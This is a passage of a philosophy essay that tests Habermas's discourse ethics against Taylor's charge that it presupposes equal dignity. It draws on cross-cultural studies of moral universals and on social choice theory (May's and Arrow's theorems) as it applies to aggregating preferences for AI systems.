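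One owner still refuses. His grandfather dug the well, and he believes that his family is better than its neighbours and that they should acknowledge this. Under a unanimity rule, his refusal would block the change. Habermas can deny him a veto because (U) concerns what people could accept for good reasons, whatever they actually say. The other villagers can weigh the grandfather's labour as a reason, and they might let the family recover its costs. The owner's claim to higher rank is harder to answer. A believer in equal dignity would reject it at once, but Habermas has to find grounds for rejecting it in the rules of argument.

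### Moral questions and ethical questions

Habermas separates moral questions, which are about what is equally good for everyone, from ethical questions, which are about what is good for me, or for us, given who we are and how we want to live. Whether the owners must share the water is a moral question. Whether the village should give up farming, or whether a daughter should stay and look after her father, is an ethical one. He expects argument to lead to universal agreement only on moral questions. On ethical questions, people may reason well and still reach different answers because their lives differ.

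His claim to neutrality depends on this distinction. (U) is supposed to be valid for people of every culture. If it contained somebody's answer to an ethical question, anyone who applied it to others would be imposing a way of life on them. Gaon (1998), in *Pluralizing Universal "Man"*, quotes Taylor's remark that Habermas sees the distinction as "the only bulwark" against aggression in the name of one's own culture. She adds that Habermas also needs it for social criticism, because he wants to condemn exploitation on grounds that do not depend on the critic's own culture.

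The political philosopher Seyla Benhabib, who is broadly sympathetic to discourse ethics, thinks the division leaves out too much of a person. As Gaon reports her argument, theories of justice tend to consider people as "generalized" others, who have the same rights and no differences that matter, rather than as "concrete" others, who each have a history, needs and attachments. But seeing a dispute from someone else's side requires knowing something about that particular person. Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance the parties are all alike, so they have no separate points of view to exchange. Benhabib would therefore have people discuss their needs and possible ways of living as well as their rights.

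Habermas replies that his participants, unlike Rawls's, bring their life histories and traditions with them, and that differences between worldviews get "full play in discourse". Gaon argues that this reply leads to a dilemma. If the participants keep their attachments, they are partial, and their agreement is not the impartial one that (U) requires. If they put their attachments aside, they become the empty selves Benhabib complained about, and Habermas has brought back Kant's purely rational subject, which he says he has given up. Either way, Gaon argues, the discussion cannot establish the line between the moral and the ethical, because participants would need to have drawn that line already to know which of their convictions to put aside.

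Rainer Forst has defended Rawls against Benhabib by pointing out that the veil of ignorance is only for choosing basic principles, and that people take up particular questions as concrete individuals. Gaon answers that this defence doesn't help Habermas, who wants to derive the principles themselves from the way real people argue. Habermas replies that attention to particular circumstances belongs to the stage at which people apply a justified norm. But he wants an impartial judge at that stage too, so the same difficulty arises there.

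Gaon's dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a procedure can be impartial even if none of the people in it are. A jury of prejudiced people can reach an impartial verdict if their prejudices differ and each juror has to convince the rest. But Habermas does ask something of the individuals. In a passage that Gaon quotes, he credits them with the ability to distance themselves for a time from the norms of "all existing forms of life". A woman who believes that God assigned each family its rank may think it a sin to treat this as one opinion among several. Joining the discussion would then require her to act against her conscience, which it doesn't require of her secular neighbour.

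### What Habermas grants to Taylor

Habermas acknowledges that his theory has a history. In *Justification and Application*, where he answers Taylor, he grants that modern morality has background assumptions and speaks of presuppositions that are "by no means morally neutral". He also maintains there that modern people can no longer rely on "collectively binding religious or metaphysical worldviews". A devout Catholic whose neighbours do not share her faith could accept this as a description of her society and still deny that the rules for living with them must leave the faith out.

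In *Communicative Ethics*, Habermas insists that the presuppositions of argument are "by no means 'normative' in the moral sense". They could still favour one morality over another, if a rule can do so without being a moral duty itself. For example, a chess club that admits anyone who can play has adopted a rule about chess, but members who think servants should not sit at a table with their masters will dislike it.

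Habermas is answering critics who call the derivation circular. They suspect that he built equal respect into the rules of argument and then derived it from them as a moral principle. He replies that open access to a discussion does not mean that norms bind everyone. In his view, people owe each other sincerity and equal chances to speak while they are arguing, and the ban on coercion covers the argument itself, not their dealings outside it.

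Habermas thinks it would be hard to dispute that (D) is neutral, but he himself allows that (U) may contain "ethnocentric assumptions". He says people first reach (U) by abduction, which means adopting a hypothesis because it would explain something, as a doctor guesses at flu from a fever. He wants to remove the suspicion of ethnocentrism by deriving (U) from the presuppositions of argument together with the conception of justification expressed in (D), although he only sketches how.

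*Modernity and morality in Habermas's discourse ethics* is much harsher, arguing that neither Habermas nor his followers have produced a formal derivation and that the one he proposed is impossible. It suggests that his turn to abduction may be a sign that he had noticed the gap. An abductive argument can make (U) reasonable to adopt, but it doesn't show that everyone who argues is already committed to it. Someone who starts from another morality may find a different hypothesis that explains his own convictions just as well.

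### From arguing to acting

Habermas's answer to the charge of circularity makes his next step harder. If the presuppositions bind people only while they argue, an owner can give every tenant a full hearing and lock the well the next morning without breaking any rule of argument.

Karl-Otto Apel, the German philosopher who developed discourse ethics alongside Habermas, avoids this gap by treating the presuppositions as ethical norms from the start. On his view, anyone who argues seriously has already acknowledged that all possible partners in discussion have equal rights, and shares responsibility with them for solving common problems. Apel claims an "ultimate justification" for these norms because no one can dispute them without self-contradiction, and any proof of them from something more basic would already rely on them.

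If Apel's version works, it gives the tenants more, because the owner who locks the well would be violating a norm he acknowledged the evening before. But the self-contradiction shows only that the owner can't deny the norm while he is arguing. For the norm to bind him on Tuesday morning, Apel has to show that what people acknowledge as arguers also binds them as owners and neighbours. Habermas, by contrast, denies that communicative reason is itself a source of norms of right action, and says it provides only weak rational motives.

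Habermas fills the gap less directly. On his account, the rules of argument yield (U), the villagers use (U) to examine a proposed norm about water, and the duty to share comes from the norm that passes, not from the rules themselves. If the villagers have really justified the norm, the owner knows that he has no good reason to lock the well, although other motives may still lead him to do it. This is a coherent account of how an argument about conduct can end in a duty, but it depends on whether the rules do yield (U).

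Albrecht Wellmer, another sympathetic critic, doubts that the result would be a moral "ought" even then. Gaon explains Wellmer's point by comparing Habermas with Kant. For Kant, a person who acts against reason acts against the conditions of his own self-respect. Habermas has dropped the metaphysics that supported this, so (U) has to be both the test of which norms are legitimate and the meaning of calling them morally right. Wellmer thinks a test of generality requires us to treat like cases alike, which is a demand of consistency. Gaon concludes that, without a further argument, discourse ethics would amount to "the purely logical imperative not to contradict ourselves".

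Ndayambaje (2017), in *What Goes Wrong in Habermas's Pragmatic Justification of (U)?*, approaches the derivation through what he calls the "fiduciary status" of the presuppositions. If arguers hold the presuppositions on trust, much less follows from them than Habermas needs. The tenants may have to assume that the owner is listening to them as equals in order to bother arguing with him. It doesn't follow that he is, or that he owes them the same attention when he decides about the water.

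Habermas argues that a sceptic cannot escape the rules of argument by refusing to argue. Gaon cites his claim that such a refusal is "an empty gesture", because the sceptic still depends on communication in everyday life. According to Habermas, the only long-run alternatives to that communication are schizophrenia and suicide. That may be true of someone who gives up all communication, but the owner can stay sane by talking honestly with his wife, his children and the other well-owners, while never discussing the price of water with a tenant.

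### From an equal say to equal weight

Suppose the owner does sit down with the tenants and lets everyone speak for as long as they like. Habermas holds that in a public discussion where everyone concerned is included and has an equal right to speak, "only reasons that give equal weight to the interests" and values of everybody can influence the outcome. This step in his argument would rule out the owner's claim to rank.

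An equal right to speak doesn't by itself give everyone's interests equal weight. Engineers meeting about a bridge may all have the same right to speak, but nobody's interests count in deciding whether the steel will hold. The villagers could also openly discuss whether the founding families' interests should count double. The owner could argue that they should, listening patiently and answering every objection. He may be wrong, but he can do all this without silencing, deceiving or threatening anyone.

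The natural reply is that he will never convince the tenants. Nobody accepts a norm just because it is good for somebody else, so a reason meant to persuade everyone must take account of everyone. This is probably the best defence of the step, but the equality now comes from the idea that justifying a norm means making it acceptable to each person in light of that person's own interests and values. A utilitarian rejects this idea, because he thinks a norm is justified if it produces the greatest total happiness, even when some people lose badly and have good reason to object. A believer who thinks a norm is justified if God commands it also rejects it. Habermas calls his conception of justification weak and "nonprejudicial", but it gives each person standing to refuse a norm, and the usual reasons for granting that standing are autonomy and equal dignity.

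Other philosophers have tried to repair the derivation by adding a modest premise about the circumstances in which people argue. This can make the inference valid, but critics then ask where the premise came from. Gaon mentions Christopher Zurn's objection that William Rehg, a careful defender of discourse ethics, favours impartial reasoning over more context-bound forms of argument without adequately showing that there is no viable alternative.

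Wellmer also objects that (U) is "quasi-circular". An agreement proves nothing if people gave it out of fear, so we have to know that the discussion gave equal weight to all interests. But the only sign that it did is that everybody agreed. In Wellmer's restatement of (U), a norm is equally in everyone's interest exactly when everyone can accept, without coercion, that it is equally in everyone's interest. One could equally say that a well is forty metres deep exactly when everyone could freely agree that it is. Read this way, (U) applies a general theory of truth to justice and adds no principle of justice.

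Wellmer suggests giving up the requirement of consensus. Gaon thinks Habermas cannot do so, because actual agreement distinguishes his theory from Kant's, in which a solitary reasoner decides what everyone could will. She is right that Habermas wants real discussions. But (U) is about what everyone "could" accept, and even a village cannot wait until everyone has accepted a norm. In practice somebody has to judge what the others would say, and that judge is in much the same position as Kant's reasoner.

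The place of interests in (U) is also disputed. Joseph Heath argues that (U) wrongly grounds moral validity in interests. He sees this as a leftover of foundationalism, the idea that justification must end in something that needs no justification itself, and says it conflicts with a theory in which anything may come up for discussion. *In Defence of the Universalization Principle in Discourse Ethics* (Abizadeh 2005) defends (U) against Heath and the numerous critics who want to abandon it. Habermas's own explanation of (U) offers one way to answer Heath. Participants begin with their interests but must be willing to revise their descriptions of themselves, so an owner may come to see that what he called his interest in deference was a fear of poverty. This answers the charge that (U) treats interests as fixed, but it doesn't show that everyone's interests weigh the same.

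### From those who can speak to everyone affected

The first presupposition protects people who could make a relevant contribution, whereas (U) concerns everyone affected, and these groups differ. A visiting engineer may have something useful to say about the well although she will never drink from it. A baby who will drink from it cannot contribute to the discussion, and neither can the villagers' future grandchildren, who will inherit an empty well if everybody draws too much. A rule against shutting out useful speakers does not require the villagers to take account of the baby or the grandchildren.

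Even among adults, a concern for good arguments gives less protection than it seems to. The owner may say that he has talked to ten tenants, that they all made the same points, and that the eleventh could add nothing new. If the purpose of including people is to collect arguments, he may be right. Habermas would object that nobody else can say yes or no for the eleventh tenant. This objection is strong for anyone who thinks her acceptance matters, but the owner was asking why it should, and Taylor's party member could ask the same about the bourgeoisie.

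Habermas concedes that the structure of communication is not enough to justify telling the members of a particular community that they ought to give up their narrower loyalties for an egalitarian morality that includes everyone. Obligations that grow out of ordinary dealings reach only as far as the family, the tribe, the city or the nation. Argument is different, he thinks, because it "points beyond all particular forms of life". A good reason does remain good across borders, and a stranger can expose a bad argument for the owner's rank as well as a neighbour can. But (U) also requires counting the stranger's interests, such as his thirst, and that requirement doesn't follow from counting his arguments.

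Habermas says the derivation of (U) needs support from premises about how societies modernise if it is to make (U) plausible. These premises belong to the account of modernity that Taylor called "acultural". Habermas adds that (U) preserves what remains of older moralities. *Modernity and morality in Habermas's discourse ethics* points out that in his original programme the moral theory, if true, was meant to be good evidence for the theory of modernisation, so the support went the other way. Both theories could still be true, but a critic who rejects both, as someone with Taylor's "cultural" view of modernity might, has no independent reason here to accept either.

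Habermas makes a similar argument about individuals. He relies on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who described moral development as a series of stages leading towards universal principles. On this account, some disagreements between moralities are differences in maturity. Gaon objects that Habermas is assuming a proper end of human development, and with it the outlook he set out to justify. She cites the psychologist Carol Gilligan, whose research suggested that a different pattern of moral thinking might be equally plausible. Evidence about how children develop could show that many people come to accept universal principles as they grow up, but to call this change an improvement, one has to think that those principles are better.

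The owner at the meeting might be mature, well informed and careful to keep every rule of argument, but following the rules will not lead him to accept (U) unless he already thinks that a tenant's thirst matters as much as his own. Habermas believes that nearly everyone has some such concern for others and acquires it long before taking part in a practical discourse.

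## Habermas's appeal to participants' moral feelings

Habermas sets out this belief in his answer to Taylor in *Justification and Application* (75–76). He argues that people learn what it is to wrong someone before they meet any philosophy. They learn it from sympathy with someone who has been injured, and from suffering or fearing an injury themselves. They learn more from experiences of considerateness, solidarity and fairness. Together these experiences give a person a moral sensibility, the capacity to notice and feel that someone is being wronged. Habermas says that moral theory cannot awaken this sensibility and does not need to.

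Suppose an owner's daughter sees a school friend bow to her father in the street. She feels ashamed and can't say why. On Habermas's view, she already knows something she couldn't have learned from any argument about (U), and her father probably knew it too when he was her age.

### Why everyone should have these feelings

Habermas (1988), in *Morality and Ethical Life*, traces the sensibility to people's dependence on one another. People become individuals only by growing up among others in a lifeworld, his term for the shared, mostly unquestioned background of habits and convictions. They learn who they are from how others speak to them and answer them, so others can harm them without touching them, by treating them with contempt or shutting them out. Habermas calls morality "a safety device" that compensates for this vulnerability. He thinks nobody can maintain an identity alone, and he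 holds others partly to blame even for a suicide, because he sees it as the result of exclusion from a shared life.

He concludes that every morality has two tasks. It has to protect individuals, which calls for equal respect for each person's dignity, and it has to protect the relationships they depend on, which calls for concern for one's neighbour. He calls these principles justice and solidarity, and traces both to the recognition people give one another whenever they talk to reach an understanding.

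People's vulnerability to one another is not enough to establish that they owe each other equal respect. Everyone may need recognition from somebody without needing the same recognition as everybody else. A servant can feel secure in his identity as the family's loyal servant. The owner may have built his identity on the tenants' bowing, so that he is the one who feels injured if they stop.

Habermas says that a universal morality depends on "a form of life that meets it halfway", and not only on people's moral sensibility. Children need an upbringing that gives them a conscience and a sense of self not tied to one role, and some institutions must already embody universal ideas about law and morality. He calls moral universalism "a historical result". It arose at the time of Rousseau and Kant in a society with suitable features, and social movements then fought for basic rights for two or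 three centuries. He thinks the intuitions behind discourse ethics would never have spread as they did without the movements' partial successes.

Habermas describes both a sensitivity that people acquire in any society and intuitions that spread with modern rights. He can hold both views if the intuitions extend the sensitivity to everyone. But Taylor's charge is much easier to answer if participants bring the extended sensitivity to the discussion.

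### Motive, evidence or content

Habermas could mean that participants supply the motive for acting on the result. The owner learns from the discussion which norm is valid, and his conscience gets him to unlock the well. Habermas accepts that his theory needs this help, since moral insights have no practical effect unless people's motives and institutions support them. The motive reading explains what gets people to behave well, but not what gives moral demands their standing, which was Taylor's question. An owner who feels ashamed has a motive for unlocking the well, but he still has to decide whether to trust the shame or get over it.

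The feelings may also be evidence. The theorist then works like a grammarian, who writes down rules that speakers already follow. *Morality and Ethical Life* supports this reading. Habermas asks there whether a procedure can account for moral intuitions that are "substantive in kind", and he says moral theory should clarify their "universal core". This is probably his best answer to the charge of inarticulacy. When he says that moralities must demand equal respect for everyone's dignity, he names the good in question. Taylor's third premise, that procedural theorists keep such judgements out of their foundations, therefore fits this essay less well than it fits *Justification and Application*.

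But the evidence reading supports Taylor's weaker claim, that discourse ethics rests on freedom and equal respect, because equal respect is now among the things the theory has to fit. The theorist also has to decide which feelings to count. The father's indignation when a tenant fails to bow is as much a feeling as his daughter's shame. A theorist who treats the shame as moral knowledge and dismisses the indignation as prejudice is using a standard that did not come from the feelings.

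On the content reading, participants supply everything under discussion and the procedure only tests it. Habermas says that real life generates the content and that moral theory cannot make "any kind of substantive contribution". This answers the suspicion that he has hidden a water policy in (U). But a procedure can also contain values in its rules and in the reason for adopting them, and his claim doesn't rule those out.

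Habermas can't easily say that his rules contain no substantive values. The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel had complained that Kant's moral test was empty because any maxim could pass it. Habermas replies that Kant's principle and his own do more than require consistency, because they "postulate the employment of a substantive moral point of view". This is a good reply to Hegel, but in making it Habermas concedes to Taylor that the test is not neutral. If (U) can reject the owners' norm, it must contain some requirement that the norm fails to meet.

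### Four cases

A young woman's parents might teach her that elders should decide for everyone else. If they are also kind to her, share food fairly and comfort her when other children hurt her, she has all the experiences on Habermas's list. When the village meets about the well, she wants what is good for the tenants but thinks the way to find out is to ask the elders, so her motive to do right doesn't lead her to join the argument.

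Her conviction is evidence against (U) unless the theorist can explain it away. Habermas can explain it by saying that societies often lack the forms of upbringing through which people learn to take part in moral argument. But she could also blame upbringing when villagers contradict their grandparents. At the meeting, she can propose that the elders decide. Everyone might accept this, but she denies that the elders' authority comes from the villagers' acceptance. Habermas calls each person's right to say yes or no "inalienable", but she thinks she never had that right. The missing value is autonomy, which her moral feelings don't supply.

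Suppose that the revolutionary who bans his opponents' newspapers also pities the editors he has jailed. His pity is useful evidence for Habermas, since a man who feels it can hardly claim that he has wronged nobody. But it doesn't change what he does, because his commitment to the revolution is stronger, and feeling pity doesn't settle which motive he should act on. Appealing to the content that participants bring to the discussion doesn't help either, since that commitment is part of what he brings.

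Habermas says that moral universalism is incompatible with the idea that the end justifies the means. He also criticises revolutionary vanguards for treating society as one large person in whose name they may act without answering to anyone. That criticism seems fair, but it won't stop the revolutionary any more than the charge of contradicting himself did. Habermas leaves open how to justify political action that aims to create the conditions for discussion where they don't yet exist. He adds that the morality of revolution is fortunately not an urgent issue "in our type of society".

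Participants' moral feelings protect those who cannot take part better than the rules of argument do. The villagers' goats also drink from the well. No presupposition of argument protects them, but a villager who can't bear to see them thirsty can raise the matter. Habermas grants that compassion for tortured animals is a moral intuition that a human-centred theory cannot fully satisfy. On the evidence reading, this is a serious admission, because the theory then fails to fit some of its own data. His account of vulnerability doesn't cover the goats, because it concerns creatures who form an identity through language. If participants supply both the motive and the content, the goats' protection depends on how much the villagers happen to care about them, and callous villagers would give them none.

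The dead can't take part either. Habermas asks whether it is "obscene" for people who benefit from past injustice to expect its victims to consent after their deaths. Here too the feeling is clear enough, but the theory doesn't explain whose consent is missing or how anyone could make up for its absence. Taylor's point that only a substantive moral insight can settle who belongs in the discussion still holds in both examples.

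The last case is a group of owners who have a full set of moral feelings, but only for one another and not for their tenants. They may grieve together, share what they have in bad years and never cheat a cousin. Habermas relied on argument to extend moral concern beyond such groups, but argument only got the tenant a hearing, so he also needs people's feelings to extend it. The owners can have all these feelings and follow the rules without ever giving her interests equal weight.

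### The charge of circularity

These cases suggest that Habermas may be arguing in a circle. He says that experiences of considerateness and fairness form moral sensibility. If fairness means counting everyone's interests equally, then anyone who has learned it already accepts equal dignity, and the procedure depends on that good, as Taylor said. But if it means only what the owners practise among cousins, people can learn it and still reject (U).

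The objection can also start from upbringing. If the procedure needs feelings that people acquire only in a form of life shaped by universal morality, their finding the procedure convincing is weak support for it, because their upbringing may be the reason they find it convincing.

In a footnote to *Morality and Ethical Life*, Habermas admits that an earlier essay of his assumed its own conclusion, because his definition of justification was so strong that it already required everyone to assent to a justified norm. Weakening the definition fixes this fault, but it doesn't remove a value that enters through the participants' feelings.

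The best reply is that sensitivity to injury is common to all humans, not particular to one culture. Children everywhere depend on the people who recognise or ignore them. Habermas traces this vulnerability to the fact that people become persons within a culture, whichever culture it is, rather than to the helplessness of infants, as a biologist might. A particular upbringing can also teach something true, as when a child learns from her grandmother that nettles sting. And indifference, rather than sensitivity, may need special training. The owner's daughter was ashamed without any lesson in equality, and her father may have to teach her not to mind.

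This reply is appealing, and part of it is a factual claim. If that claim is right, people in very different societies should recognise at least some of the same wrongs. For the reply to help Habermas against Taylor, they should also share some concern for people as equals.

### Sixty societies

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested a theory that morality consists of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. They predicted that people everywhere would regard seven kinds of cooperative behaviour as morally good. They used an existing sample of 60 societies in six regions of the world, drawn from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies. The archive holds at least 1,200 pages on each society, and at least one professional ethnographer had lived in each for more than a year and knew the language.

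They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources. Two of the authors read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third person, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two had found relevant. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree completely, was 0.58 overall. The three raters discussed their differences until they agreed on everything.

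Of the 962 observations, 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of the Pacific. An ethnographer reported that they admired open stealing because it showed dominance, though seven other passages described the Chuuk as valuing respect for property. The behaviours appeared about equally often in every region, but some behaviours were much more common than others.

| Behaviour described as good | Societies (of 60) | Share |
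|---|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 54 | 90% |
| Helping kin | 47 | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 44 | 73% |
| Reciprocating, including revenge | 43 | 72% |
| Respecting superiors | 35 | 58% |
| Being brave | 32 | 53% |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 | 15% |

Curry and colleagues counted dividing resources only when people did it to settle or prevent a dispute, so the low figure for it does not mean that most societies lack a sense of fairness. Ethnographers often reported praise for sharing and generosity, but the raters usually couldn't tell whether the generosity was toward relatives, friends or people in general. Agreement between raters on dividing resources was low (kappa = 0.14) because the third rater had included ordinary sharing. Societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to show more of the seven values, so a missing value may just mean that nobody wrote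 about it.

The near-unanimity also calls for caution, because the coding instructions allowed a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" to count as approval. Some of the approval may therefore come from the ethnographers who used such phrases. Still, the raters also looked for condemnation of the seven behaviours and found almost none, which is evidence against the view that moral values vary without limit.

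Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the analysis to 256 societies by adding 196 from the same archive. They had software count words associated with keeping or breaking the seven kinds of rule, instead of reading each passage themselves. They and five colleagues first listed suitable words and phrases, then used a lexical database to find related ones. Some of the database's suggestions were irrelevant, such as terms for male genitalia in place of "member", so two of the authors checked the expanded lists. The authors again found most of the seven values in most societies and in all regions, with minor differences between regions and between ways of making a living. They also report that a comparison with the earlier hand coding supported the machine coding.

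The larger sample makes it less likely that the original 60 societies were unusual. But the confirmation is only partly independent, since Curry worked on both studies and both used the same archive. Counting words also reveals less about feelings than reading the text does. A high count for words about deference shows that an ethnographer wrote a lot about deference, but not whether the people described felt respect or fear.

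### Injuries and wrongs

Both studies examine norms, but Habermas's reply is about what people feel. The psychologist Paul Bloom, in a comment published with the 60-society study, complains that its theory leaves out the role of reason and emotion in moral judgement. He thinks hitting someone is a better candidate for the core of morality than disrespect for property, and he cites research in which the youngest babies psychologists can test respond to physical attacks as wrong. This research would support Habermas, since babies that young cannot have learned their response from moral philosophy.

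Curry and colleagues' theory predicts that people judge harm by its context, so that they consider battery bad, punishment and self-defence good, and some harm in conflicts between groups morally neutral. The authors say this prediction still needs testing. If it is correct, people everywhere may notice the same injury but disagree about whether it is wrong. Habermas needs them to agree that it is wrong as well as that it hurts, because an owner can see that humiliation hurts a tenant and still think she deserves it.

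Research on variation suggests the same conclusion, though much of it addresses different questions. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, 2015) examines the local limits of moral judgement, the problem raised by the owners' loyalty to their cousins. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* criticises the cooperation theory for neglecting disgust, which another well-known theory treats as the basis of a separate concern with purity. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* questions whether theories of universal moral foundations cover the full range of moral concerns in non-Western societies, and starts instead from traditional lists of acts that bring divine punishment.

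*Gods are watching and so what?* warns that evidence from ethnographic databases can suffer from systematic gaps, unrepresentative samples and outdated coding schemes. The warning concerns research on gods who punish wrongdoing, but gaps in the record also affect the study of cooperation. Curry and colleagues chose their sample partly to reduce the effect of neighbouring societies copying one another, and they acknowledge that their choice doesn't eliminate it.

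### Cooperation without equality

Even if all seven values are universal, people may rank them differently. Curry and colleagues could not measure how strongly people held each value or how they resolved conflicts between them, but their impression was that some societies put family before group and others did the reverse. The philosopher David Wong, another commentator on the study, gives an example from within one tradition. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, whereas the later Confucian Xunzi said that a son should follow righteousness when it conflicts with his father's wishes. Both men valued family and justice, so we cannot tell which of them was right from the values they shared.

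People can also agree that fairness matters but disagree about what is fair. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, also commenting on the study, describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. The harder worker thought it fairer to divide the earnings in proportion to work, while the other player thought equal shares were fairer, so each preferred the rule that paid them more. Habermas could reasonably say that this is why the players need a discussion, but they can't resolve it just by appealing to their shared feeling for fairness.

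The cooperation theory doesn't predict equal treatment. In the bargaining model that Curry and colleagues use, one solution is to divide a resource in proportion to each side's power, which gives equal shares only when the two sides are equally strong. By that standard, the well-owners' terms could be a successful division. Respect for property doesn't guarantee equality either, because the societies in the sample differed over who could own what, and in some of them people could own other people.

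The owners would do well on the list of seven behaviours. They help their kin, stand by their group, repay favours, leave other people's property alone and teach their children to respect superiors. Equal dignity is not on the list, so the study can't show that people in these societies lacked it. Wong raises a similar doubt about autonomy, asking whether the seven behaviours leave room for the freedom to pursue one's own idea of a worthwhile life.

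The evidence therefore gives some support to Habermas's claim that moral norms have a common core, but less to his claim that the core includes equality. A theorist who reconstructed morality from these records would have to include respect for superiors, which ethnographers reported in more than half of the societies. Habermas could exclude it by arguing that a tenant's word is worth as much as an owner's. That is a good reason, but it assumes the belief in equal dignity that he had hoped not to rely on.

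## Values built into rules for counting and combining preferences

Aggregation depends on a prior decision about who may vote and how much each vote counts. It seems to avoid the difficulty that Habermas ran into, because voters don't have to convince one another, so the designer of a vote doesn't have to derive equal respect from the rules of argument. But if the tenants can outvote the owner because every villager has one vote, someone must already have decided that tenants may vote and that their votes count as much as his.

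Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, sorts the decisions involved in counting and combining preferences into standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). He argues that designers can't leave these decisions to the AI system, because somebody has to make them to set up any process that could reconsider them. In the United States, for example, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

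Baum also asks why designers would want a system to have society's values instead of their own. Some designers think it unfair to impose their views. Baum quotes Yudkowsky's remark that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else", which openly appeals to equal dignity. Others expect a crowd to judge better than an individual, but then they need a standard of better judgement that doesn't come from the crowd. Still others would rather not think about ethics and hope to hand the problem to the public. Baum's three decisions are a problem for this last group, because each is an ethical question that comes up before the public has answered anything.

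### A hundred people and one assistant

A company has to decide how its assistant should respond to people making choices about end-of-life care. Under policy A, the assistant declines to discuss the choice and refers them to a doctor. Under B, it explains the medical and legal options but gives no advice. Under C, it also helps them think through which option suits them. The company asks 100 people to rank the policies.

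| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | C | B | A |
| 25 | B | C | A |

Suppose the 35 people who put C first are seriously ill or are caring for someone who is. They could argue that their votes should count double because they have the most at stake. C would then have a majority, with 70 of 135 first choices. Someone who insists on one vote each may be right to reject this argument, but she is taking a side. Equal dignity supports one vote each if it means that everyone's judgement deserves the same weight, but it may support double votes if it means that everyone's interests do.

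The company also had to choose which hundred people to ask. Baum points out that about a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and that future generations and animals have no vote unless designers find someone to vote on their behalf. If a self-driving car learns its habits from its passengers, the people who breathe its fumes have no standing. If AI systems had standing, somebody could copy them in large numbers, and equal votes could then let them decide the result.

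The choice of how to measure people's values matters as much as the choice of whom to ask. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. An AI system that watches her driving will learn to speed, while one that gives her a questionnaire will learn to save energy. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The yearly rates ranged from −6%, at which the future matters more than the present, to infinity, at which it doesn't matter at all, and much of the variation seems to come from how the studies measured them. Replacing people's stated views with the views they would hold on reflection only adds choices about how they should reflect.

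The company's ballots record the order of people's preferences but not their strength. The 40 people who put A first may think B is almost as good or completely unacceptable.

### Three winners from the same ballots

With everyone counting once, the winner depends on the aggregation rule.

| Rule | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality (most first choices) | A 40, C 35, B 25 | A |
| Runoff between the top two | C 60, A 40 | C |
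| Borda count (2 points for first place, 1 for second, 0 for third) | B 125, C 95, A 80 | B |
| Pairwise majority votes | B beats A 60–40 and C 65–35 | B |

Plurality chooses A, although 60 people think it the worst policy. In the runoff, the company drops B for having the fewest first choices, although B would have beaten either of the others head to head. The Borda count rewards wide acceptability and chooses B, which nobody ranks last. People who want the option with the most devoted supporters have a reason to prefer plurality, while those who want an option that few would resent have a reason to prefer Borda. Baum concludes that society has no single aggregate ethical view for a designer to discover.

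Social choice theory, the mathematical study of such rules, makes the disagreement more exact by stating conditions, called axioms, that a rule might satisfy. Let ≻ᵢ be voter i's ranking, let a profile P = (≻₁, …, ≻ₙ) list every voter's ranking, and let F be a rule that turns each profile into a collective ranking F(P). Four axioms come up most often.

- Anonymity, in the weaker sense that Estlund found in majority rule, requires F(≻₁, …, ≻ₙ) = F(≻π(1), …, ≻π(n)) for every reordering π of the voters. Nobody's rank, wealth or expertise adds weight to a ballot, and neither does serious illness.
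- Neutrality requires F(ρP) = ρF(P) for every relabelling ρ of the options. No option has a head start. A company that would adopt C only with two-thirds support violates neutrality, and so does one that refuses to adopt a cruel policy however popular it is.
- Pareto requires F(P) to rank x above y whenever x ≻ᵢ y for every voter i. No outsider can overrule what all the voters agree on. This gives the group a kind of autonomy, but it also means that harm to anyone outside the group never counts against a unanimous choice.
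- Independence requires F(P) and F(P′) to order x and y in the same way whenever every voter orders x and y in P′ as in P. The choice between two options should depend only on what people think of those two, so an organiser can't reverse it by adding a third.

The Borda count violates independence. If the 35 people who rank C > B > A switch to C > A > B, the totals become A 115, C 95 and B 90. B falls below C although nobody has changed their mind about B and C. A defender of Borda can reply that this is reasonable, because placing A between C and B is some evidence that these people strongly prefer C to B. Accepting independence means not using that evidence.

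### May's theorem and Arrow's theorem

The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that always produces a result (possibly a tie) and satisfies anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness. Positive responsiveness means that if an option is winning or tied and one voter moves towards it while nobody moves away, that option wins.

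The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of voters on each side matters. If the numbers are equal, swapping the labels x and y leaves them unchanged, so neutrality requires a tie. If some indifferent voters then switch to x one at a time, positive responsiveness makes x the winner after the first switch and keeps it the winner after each later one. So the option with more supporters always wins.

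A rule that declares every vote a tie and then tosses a coin satisfies anonymity and neutrality. Of the conditions in May's theorem, only positive responsiveness excludes it. That condition therefore contains the claim that numbers should count, which Estlund found missing from appeals to fairness.

The conditions conflict when there are three or more options. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) traces modern social choice theory to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow wanted a rule that accepts every possible profile and always produces a complete and transitive ranking. A ranking is transitive if x comes above z whenever x comes above y and y above z. He proved that, for a finite group of voters, any such rule that satisfies Pareto and independence has a dictator, a voter whose preference between any two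 options decides their order in the collective ranking, whatever the other voters prefer.

Majority voting between pairs of options can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. Baum gives the standard example, in which one person ranks A > B > C, another B > C > A and a third C > A > B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

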